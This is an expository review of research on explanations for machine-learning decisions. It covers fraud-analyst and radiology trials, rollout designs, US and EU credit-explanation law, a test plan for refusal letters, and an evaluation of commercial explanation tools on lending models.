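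Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the trial with the same three analysts and made it more like their job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, which the first trial had raised to 50%, and let analysts escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers used 500 orders per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

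They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

dollar regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

A legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because the customer will probably spend another $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes card-processor charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper gives this weight as −3, which would make missed fraud a gain in its printed formula, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

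| Analysts saw | Accuracy, first trial | Time, first trial | Accuracy, second trial | Fraud caught, second trial | Dollar regret, second trial | Time, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
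| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | | | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the first trial, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

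In the second trial, the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points, a significant gain, but barely changed dollar regret. Analysts with the score blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraud, and blocking a legitimate order costs less than approving a fraudulent one. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. If all orders had the same value, that analyst would have a dollar regret of about 13%, worse than the real analysts in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest dollar regret, although neither differed significantly from the score alone.

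The new measure therefore removed the apparent benefit of the score. It does not explain why the apparent benefit of the explanations disappeared, because they did not improve accuracy in the second trial either. The fraud rate, the option to escalate and the number of orders also changed, so it is unclear which change mattered, or whether the first result was chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of costs for each kind of mistake and found no significant difference in dollar regret under any of them.

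Amarasinghe and colleagues found that, compared with the score alone, explanations slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per order with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The times compared include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. Without the penalties, analysts spent about 38 seconds on an order with the score alone, 42 to 49 seconds with real explanations, and 49 to 53 seconds with fake ones. Roughly 6 of SHAP's 16 seconds came from about five extra escalations in 500 orders, which could easily be due to chance. Analysts probably spent the other 10 seconds reading and checking the explanations. One analyst said in an interview that they double-checked the explanations, while another stopped using any that made no sense.

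The analysts felt more confident with explanations. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. LIME had the worst dollar regret, even though a satisfaction survey would have favoured it.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, though they were all the organisation had. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall in fraud caught from 49% to 39% could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the fake ones last. Analysts may have learned to skim by the end, which would make SHAP seem slower by comparison. The trial is good evidence that these explanations gave these analysts no large benefit, but weaker evidence of how much time they added.

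### Trials where explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran a cleaner comparison and found a clear benefit. They randomly assigned Siemens factory workers to inspect photographs of electronic products with either an AI quality score alone or that score plus a heatmap of where the defect might be. In a second trial, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for images with a defect or lesion and one for images without.

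| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers with heatmaps were better at both following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, and they took no longer (4.9 seconds per image versus 5.0). The radiologists also followed the AI more often when it was right, but they overruled fewer of its mistakes, so their gain may have come mostly from agreeing more with a fairly accurate model.

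Fok and Weld's argument about verification fits the difference between the factory and the fraud desk. A factory worker can check a highlighted spot on a circuit board for a missing component, but a fraud analyst who reads that the delivery address raised the risk still doesn't know whether the buyer stole the card. Lending is more like the fraud case, except when the explanation points to an error in the file.

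Explanations can also draw attention away from what they explain. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people welcomed explanations of an AI's advice on shift plans, but these did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests that reading the explanation replaced some of their checking.

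Some trials with impressive results don't isolate the effect of explanations. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) gave some of 14 Chinese securities regulators reports on companies' possibly exaggerated claims about AI. Those with the reports found 28 percentage points more of the true cases of exaggeration and worked 43% faster than colleagues with standard tools. But those colleagues had no AI verdict, so the verdict alone might have produced the whole gain.

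### Tracking the work itself

In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a model that uses about 1,400 features to predict when a turbine's brake pad will wear out early. Engineers then decide whether to send technicians up to look. The researchers planned to track performance indicators for one to three months after launch and compare them with similar past periods, rather than run formal experiments. They had concluded from an earlier child welfare project that user studies take too much of people's time, often outside working hours, and miss much of the complexity of real decisions. The paper reports no results.

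The researchers considered three indicators. Turbine downtime is close to what the company cares about, but it has many causes. Brake-pad failures relative to inspections are more specific, but only about one pad fails each month. At that rate, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in three months by luck, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence. The researchers leaned towards the third indicator, the share of alerts that engineers investigate further, because it is practical to track and, they thought, reflects the quality of decisions. But it may instead reflect how persuasive the explanations are, since a convincing explanation of a false alarm would also raise the share and send a technician up a turbine unnecessarily.

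Live tracking covers real cases with real consequences, takes little extra time, and can continue long enough for people to learn to use an explanation or stop reading it. But it makes it hard to tell what caused a change. If downtime falls after launch, the cause could be the model's alerts, the explanations, the new screens, calmer weather or a better batch of brake pads. Comparing the results with a similar past period accounts for some of the weather's effect, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model, because the two were launched together.

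### A staged rollout with the explanation on or off

A lender can keep the advantages of live tracking and still isolate the explanation's effect by giving every loan officer the same model and recommendation and varying only whether the officer sees the explanation. Applicants receive their letters either way. The software should compute and store the explanation in both conditions so that the lender can later compare cases with similar reasons. The lender should also keep the model fixed throughout the trial, since an update would make it hard to separate the update's effect from the explanation's.

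*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends a pilot without explanations to show how much room there is for improvement. A lender that runs one for a month can also record each loan officer's normal speed and accuracy. If officers already reject nearly all wrong recommendations, explanations can do little except save time.

The easiest way to assign explanations is to randomise by application, so that each officer sees them on some files and not on others. This works badly if seeing explanations gradually changes officers' habits. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analysed this problem for AI advice in general and found that only 51 of 274 published trials had dealt with repeated exposure. Suppose officers who always see explanations gradually come to accept 20 percentage points more recommendations, right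 and wrong alike. If half the files have explanations and the habit grows in proportion, the trial will miss 10 of those points, and the lender will underestimate the eventual rise in overreliance.

Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is to randomise people. Some officers always have explanations, some never do, and others have them switched on or off at staggered times. These invented results are for the fourth month of such a trial:

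| Officers' explanations | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Never on | 40% |
| Switched on this month | 30% |
| On since the start | 45% |
| On since the start, switched off this month | 50% |

Explanations initially reduce acceptance of wrong recommendations by 10 points. Habit then adds 15 points, so after four months acceptance is 5 points higher than without explanations. A trial lasting a week or two would have found only the initial reduction. The officers also seem to have become worse at working without explanations, since they now accept 10 points more errors than colleagues who never had them (last row).

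In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the staggered design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. A lender with 30 officers would do better to leave explanations on for half of them and off for the rest throughout the trial, and compare each officer's change since the pilot. If officers in the same branch discuss the explanations, the lender should randomise whole branches.

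For each case, the log should record the recommendation, the officer's decision, the time taken, any escalation and how long it took, and whether the officer opened the explanation. The lender should also choose its cost formula, a bank's equivalent of dollar regret, before the trial starts. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure favours the product.

Repayment records show only bad approvals, so to find wrong refusals the lender can ask senior staff to review a random sample of refusals without seeing the recommendation or the explanation. It can also add invented applications to the queue, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, to test overreliance without harming anyone. Fake explanations like those in the second fraud trial should be used only on these invented applications.

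A rollout has to run long enough to measure the effect of explanations on errors. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of these that officers accept. It needs about 385 wrong recommendations, and so about 7,700 files, in each condition. If times per case have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, detecting a five-second delay takes only about 2,300 files in each. Both figures should be higher in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. A rollout that stops early is therefore likely to show how much time explanations add, but not whether they prevent mistakes.

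## What the law requires and how to turn it into tests

A trial can show that explanations save loan officers time or prevent mistakes, but not that a refusal letter is lawful. US law specifies what a lender's statement of reasons must contain, while European law defines the right to an explanation more generally. Neither sets a minimum fidelity score, so lenders have to develop their own tests from the legal wording.

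### The US duty to state reasons

The duty to send adverse action notices dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B sets out the details, and the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how to apply them. It requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

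These rules require fidelity rather than plausibility. A lender must give the actual reason for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The interpretation gives "age of automobile" as an example. In the earlier example of a model that refused someone for having just received wages, the letter would have to name recent wages, however odd that looked.

In other ways the rules require less than most attribution tools provide. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The rules also set no number of reasons, although according to the interpretation more than four are unlikely to help.

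The stated reason must closely match the factor the model used. Regulation B's instructions for its sample forms, as copied on CustomsMobile, warn lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the list if the model used a different one. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a broader factor.

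When a lender uses both a model and loan officers, the source of the reasons in a refusal letter depends on how the application was refused. If the model refuses it outright, the reasons must come from the model. If the application passes the model but an officer refuses it after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the letter must draw on both. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would then give only some of the reasons, so the lender must also record the officer's.

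A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that buy credit scores to disclose the key factors that lowered the applicant's score. Under the interpretation, this list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Two CFPB circulars explained how the duty applies to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

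The withdrawal removed an official statement that complexity is no excuse, but it did not amend the regulation, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation also stayed the same. The practical change is that the CFPB announced it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. It also noted that the states, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the banking regulators have overlapping powers.

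The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule left the notice requirements in place, and the bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. According to the same summary, another rule in May 2026 dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Outside researchers will therefore have less data for checking those reasons.

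Some states are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A lender in Colorado will need both a short list of reasons for the federal notice and a complete list of the data AI used for the state.

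### The European duties

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

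According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court had already found Dun & Bradstreet in breach of the GDPR, and the court responsible for enforcing this finding asked what the company had to do in practice. The CJEU answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

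The word "actually" makes this a fidelity requirement, much like the American one. The intelligibility requirement goes further than Regulation B. According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judgment suggests a court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

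A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade secrets*, the company cannot settle the question itself and must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, so lenders have argued that it does not apply when a person signs off the refusal. The court limited that argument in an earlier case, SCHUFA (December 2023), by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

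Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids the problem because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, but it works through national laws, so a lender needs to check the law in each country where it operates.

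The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Article 13 requires the system's supplier to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and to provide instructions. Under Article 86, people significantly harmed by a decision have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the lender, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it may add little for many refused borrowers.

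| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Main content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Principal reasons, accurately described | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person who asks | Procedure and principles actually applied | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer who asks | Explanation of the assessment, with a right to review | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
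| AI Act, Article 13 | Lender, from its supplier | How to interpret and use the output | 2 August 2026 as adopted |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person who asks | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 as adopted |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. A lender should check the amended text before relying on the original dates, but it has little reason to delay testing, because the GDPR and the directive do not depend on those dates.

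### Which applicant to compare with

A lender has to turn the legal phrase "principal reasons" into a calculation. The official interpretation gives two example methods for scoring systems. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

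Both examples assume a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, which is why Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo used Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues describe the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The lender first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that it can name in a letter. It then picks an approved applicant as a reference, divides the gap in log-odds between the denied applicant and the reference among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

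Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure has a fidelity score built into it. Suppose a letter names a set R of k factors. The evaluator resets various groups of factors S to the reference values, giving most weight to very small and very large groups, and calculates

corr( v(N) − v(N∖S), |R ∩ S| / k ),

where |R ∩ S| is the number of named factors in the group. A letter scores well if resetting more of its named factors goes with a larger fall in the log-odds. The letter that the Wells Fargo procedure picks always has the highest possible score for its length. A vendor could therefore report this correlation as evidence of fidelity when it only confirms that the software sorted the Shapley values correctly.

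The choice of reference applicant can change the letter. On a scorecard that simply adds points, each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall from the reference. In this invented example, applicants need 120 points and the refused applicant has 95:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 38 | 57 | 75 |
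| Debt payments | 21 | 35 | 40 | 47 |
| Length of credit history | 24 | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 17 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 95 | 125 | 162 | 200 |

The refused applicant's largest shortfalls against people who just passed are in debt payments (14 points) and credit history (11), so a letter with two reasons would list those. Against all applicants, the largest are in income (22) and debt payments (19), and a comparison with the strong applicant gives the same two reasons. Matching the people who just passed on debt payments and credit history would raise the refused applicant's total to exactly 120, while matching them on income and debt payments would raise it only to 112.

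Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it is partly meant to show people where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. But their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, which is closer to the strong applicant in the table. Few real people may be that strong on every input.

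The argument from purpose is persuasive, but the legal text supports it less firmly. Shanklin and colleagues cite the interpretation's first example, which compares the applicant with people who just passed. The interpretation equally accepts its second example, which compares the applicant with everyone. In the invented case, a lender that names income and debt payments would be following one of the official methods, even though the letter would be less useful to this applicant.

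Joint effects make factors even harder to rank. In the four-factor example used earlier, Shapley values rank one factor below others even though correcting it alone would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that settles how to rank such factors.

Grouping features into factors also affects the ranking and deserves as much scrutiny as the reference. Suppose an applicant's scorecard shows a shortfall of 10 points on income and 4 points on each of three measures of credit history. Income ranks first if the lender lists the three measures separately, but credit history ranks first if the lender combines them into one factor with a shortfall of 12. A broad group can also produce a phrase that is too vague, such as "credit references" for a lender that considers only bank references.

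### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to measure how well families of explanation methods suit the Act. They took ten methods that each appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. A legal expert on the team coded the provisions for who must receive each explanation, what it must cover, and whether it comes before or after a decision. The team then translated each duty into properties such as fidelity, stability and brevity, and marked each property as mandatory, preferable or partly required.

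Next, the researchers graded every method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They used GPT-4o to generate the first set of grades from the literature, then reviewed those grades against published studies and changed every one. They did not run any of the methods on a model.

A formula combines the grades. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The formula averages the properties within each category, then averages the categories. For Article 86, the published grades give these results:

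| Method | What it produces | Fidelity | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attributions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Short if-then rules | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules guided by SHAP values | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Features whose presence or absence decides the case | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
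| ICE | A curve for each case as one feature varies | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | Rules and linear terms | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | A tree that imitates the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | A simple local model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The tenth method, PDP, plots average curves for the whole model. Sovrano and colleagues exclude it from Article 86 because an average cannot explain a single decision. They exclude LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE from Article 11 because these methods explain single decisions, while the article requires documentation of the whole system before its release. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76), followed in both cases by RuleSHAP and then PDP.

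This matching of method to duty is the most useful part of the study, because it rests on what each method can describe. The order of the remaining methods is much less secure. RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE have the same overall score for Article 86, but only RuleSHAP appears in the published top three. Anchors would drop from second place to fifth if its grade for naming only factors that matter were one point lower. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights and found the rankings stable, but they didn't vary the grades, which depend more on judgement. SHAP would stay first after a one-point change to any single grade.

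The scale makes weak methods look better than they are. The formula divides each grade by 5, so a method with the lowest possible grade on everything would still score 0.20.

Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP a perfect mark for fidelity when it uses exact Shapley values, but warn that approximations may do worse. The scorecard example shows that, even with exact values, the choice of reference can determine which reasons a letter contains. Sovrano and colleagues also graded the method in general, while the law concerns the explanation that a particular person receives.

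Article 86 also entitles the person to know the AI system's role in the decision, which none of these methods can explain. An attribution describes how the inputs affected the model's estimate, but not whether an officer reviewed the estimate, could have overruled it, or relied on anything else. The lender has to get that information from its own procedures.

### A test plan for the loan example

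Software teams often write explanation requirements too loosely to test. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that such a requirement should state who needs the explanation, in what situation, in what form and detail, and how someone will check it. The plan below applies this advice to the lender in the running example. The pass marks are suggestions because none of the laws sets a number.

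| Requirement | Evidence | Test | Pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons name only factors the model scored | List linking each phrase to model inputs | Vary each factor across many applications and rerun the model | The estimate responds to every factor | Model validators |
| No principal reason is missing | Stored application, model and reference group | Recalculate the ranking exactly or with a long run | Same reasons, apart from near-ties | Model validators |
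| The letter covers the whole decision | Log of the model's and officer's decisions | Check whether the model, the officer or both refused | Reasons come from the right source every time | Compliance staff |
| The final wording is accurate | Letters as sent | Two readers match each phrase to a factor without seeing the ranking | No errors in 300 letters | Compliance staff |
| Stated changes would alter the result | Counterfactuals given to applicants | Rerun the application with each change | The decision changes every time | Internal auditor |
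| People understand the letter | Answers from people like the applicants | Ask what counted and how to challenge it | 80% answer correctly | Outside researcher |
| People can contest a refusal | Mock refusals with planted errors, and real complaints | Compare letter designs, and follow complaints through to a decision | More errors of each type caught, with no rise in mistaken challenges | Outside researcher and a senior credit officer |
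| Records allow reconstruction | Archived files | Someone outside the team rebuilds 50 decisions | Estimate, reasons and letter all match | Internal auditor |

The validators should not work for the team that built the explanation layer. They also need to choose the reference group and the grouping of features before they begin, so that they can't pick whichever settings reproduce the letters.

The first test has to cover many applications because a factor can matter without changing the estimate for a particular applicant, as with the earlier penalty that either of two factors could trigger.

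If the fourth and fifth reasons still have almost equal Shapley values after a longer run, the lender can name both, because the interpretation discourages giving more than four reasons but does not forbid it.

The wording test checks the letter itself, because mistakes can enter after the calculation. For example, one of the language models that Geng and colleagues tested misstated a count of delinquencies. If a lender checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no errors, it can have 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. For a lender that sends 20,000 refusals a year, that could still mean up to about 200 wrong letters.

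Counterfactuals take the least compute to check, because each needs only one run of the model. In the running example, a rerun with an income of £45,000 would confirm that the application is approved. A rerun with debt payments cut to 20% of income would show that a letter promising approval for that change was wrong.

To test comprehension, the lender should recruit people with a similar range of education and financial experience to its applicants, and report results separately for groups that may struggle to understand the letter. If 85% of 200 readers answer correctly, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 90%. The questions should also check whether readers infer things the letter does not claim, such as that improving the listed factors guarantees approval.

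An applicant may understand a letter and still be unable to contest the decision. In the FCA's experiment, learning more about the algorithm helped people spot wrong data but made them worse at spotting bad logic, so a test of whether people can contest decisions has to plant several kinds of error and score each kind separately. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who catch an error takes about 385 people for each design. The lender should also track real challenges to see whether anyone reviews them and how often the decision changes, because spotting an error doesn't help an applicant if nobody reads the complaint.

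To allow reconstruction, the lender has to keep the application exactly as the model received it, the versions of the model and explanation software, the reference group, the officer's notes and the letter. If the explanation uses random sampling, the lender also has to keep the random seed, the number that lets the software repeat its draws. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. A lender that overwrites its model every quarter would have the paperwork from a year-old refusal but could not check the reasons.

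### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A lender can pass most of these tests and still choose the explanation that suits it. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues for the warning that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that people will find hard to contest. With the invented scorecard, a lender that expects arguments over its credit-history records could compare applicants with the average of everyone, and its letters would then mention income more often. The lender would not have to falsify anything, and the official interpretation would allow the method.

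Fixing the method in advance and using it for every applicant prevents the lender from picking reasons case by case, but the lender can still pick a convenient method at the start. An auditor can check how much this choice matters by recalculating the letters under the other permitted reference and reporting how many would change. A change in 3% of letters hardly matters, but if 40% change, the lender should have to justify its reference. The best argument available is that the reference is close to the pass mark.

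This check requires access to the model, which the person who receives the letter does not have. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a US campaign group, wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The group criticised new guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, for not addressing unexplained refusals. Regulation B already obliges lenders to give refused consumers specific reasons, at least on request, whatever model they use. The audits would add more than the guaranteed explanation, because they would let someone other than the lender check whether those reasons are true.

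A deeper objection is that an accurate technical explanation may not help anyone dispute a decision. The "recent wages" letter, for example, is true but tells the applicant nothing useful. Sovrano and colleagues similarly contrast researchers, who tend to see explanations as descriptions of algorithms, with the law, which uses them to support accountability and human control. The objection is strong against a lender that measures only fidelity, but weaker against fidelity testing itself, because a person who receives a false reason is even less able to object. An explanation alone is not enough, so the Consumer Credit Directive combines it with a right to a review.

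Passing every test would not prove that the lender had complied with the law. Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance, but they also suggest reading a score as a percentage of regulatory alignment. That reading is a mistake, because a refusal letter that scores 0.80 overall is not 80% lawful. A court could decide that a phrase is too vague even though 80% of readers understood it, or that a factor was a principal reason even though the lender's method ranked it fifth.

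Test records can still help a lender in a dispute. Regulation B excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors, and it requires the lender to correct the notice as soon as possible. If a software fault swaps two reasons, a lender that tests its letters regularly can use the records as evidence of such procedures. The excuse does not cover errors of legal judgement, so it would not protect a lender that deliberately chose a method the rules do not allow.

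## A trial of commercial explanation tools in lending

Lenders can build an explanation layer from open-source code or buy one from a vendor. The US nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school tested products from seven companies by having them explain the same lending models. The first results came out in April 2022 and an expanded version in July 2023, according to FinRegLab's *Fact Sheet*. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of its kind. However, one of the study's funders, JPMorgan Chase, is a lender.

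The products have probably changed since then, but most relied on SHAP or LIME, and Geng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that financial institutions still commonly use both.

### The models, the applicants and the tools

Blattner and colleagues used records from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, covering people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models to predict serious default within two years of opening the card. The two simple models, a logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability) and a small neural network, each used 44 features. The two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, each used all 652 features in the data. The complex models were more accurate. When comparing a person who defaulted with one who did not, XGBoost gave the defaulter the higher estimated risk 87% of the time, compared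 with 82% for the logistic regression.

The researchers treated anyone with an estimated chance of default above 10% as refused. They drew 3,000 people at random from those XGBoost refused and asked for four reasons for each person under each model. Some of them would have passed under one of the other models, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

The seven companies were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six took part in the tests on adverse action notices. Five of the six supplied reasons, and the other only looked for ways to get applicants approved. The researchers added four open-source tools, which made nine sets of reasons in total:

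- Four tools chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values, which are the ones that raised the estimated chance of default most.
- Two chose the largest SHAP values regardless of sign.
- Three used LIME.

Blattner and colleagues concealed which company produced which result and changed the labels from one part of the study to the next. A lender can therefore use the trial to compare methods but not to choose a vendor.

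### Two fidelity tests without an answer key

Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests.

The nearest-neighbour test checks whether the model approved another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. For example, the reasons given for a refusal might be two late payments, heavy card use, six recent inquiries and a short credit history. If the model approves someone else with almost the same four values, something outside the list must have affected the decision. A low share of approved neighbours therefore indicates high fidelity.

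The perturbation test changes the four named features and records how far the estimated chance of default falls. Numerical features move by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, unless that would take them outside the range in the data. In the main version, yes-or-no features always flip, even if this makes the application worse, and categories change at random. A stricter version that allowed only favourable changes gave similar results.

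The researchers then made the same kind of change to four random features and to the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. The correlated features are the harder comparison, because a tool can easily pick a feature that is only correlated with the one the model used. A letter naming that feature would be false. Shanklin and colleagues note that US legislators wanted adverse action notices to discourage discrimination, which the notices cannot do if a lender can name an innocuous factor instead of the real one.

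| Model | How the tools chose reasons | Neighbours approved | Change in estimated default | Refusals reversed | Beat correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% |
| Complex | Largest SHAP values, either sign | about 19% | about −1 point | about 7% | about 88% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% |
| Complex | Random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% | |
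| Logistic regression | Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | −7 points | 9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Largest SHAP values, either sign | about 6% | about −1 point | about 6% | about 75% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% | |

The last three columns come from the perturbation test. The "either sign" figures are approximate because each is the difference between two rounded averages.

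On the complex models, the four tools that used positive SHAP values did best on every measure. Their neighbours were approved only 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the tool, so the choice of method mattered more than the vendor's implementation. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

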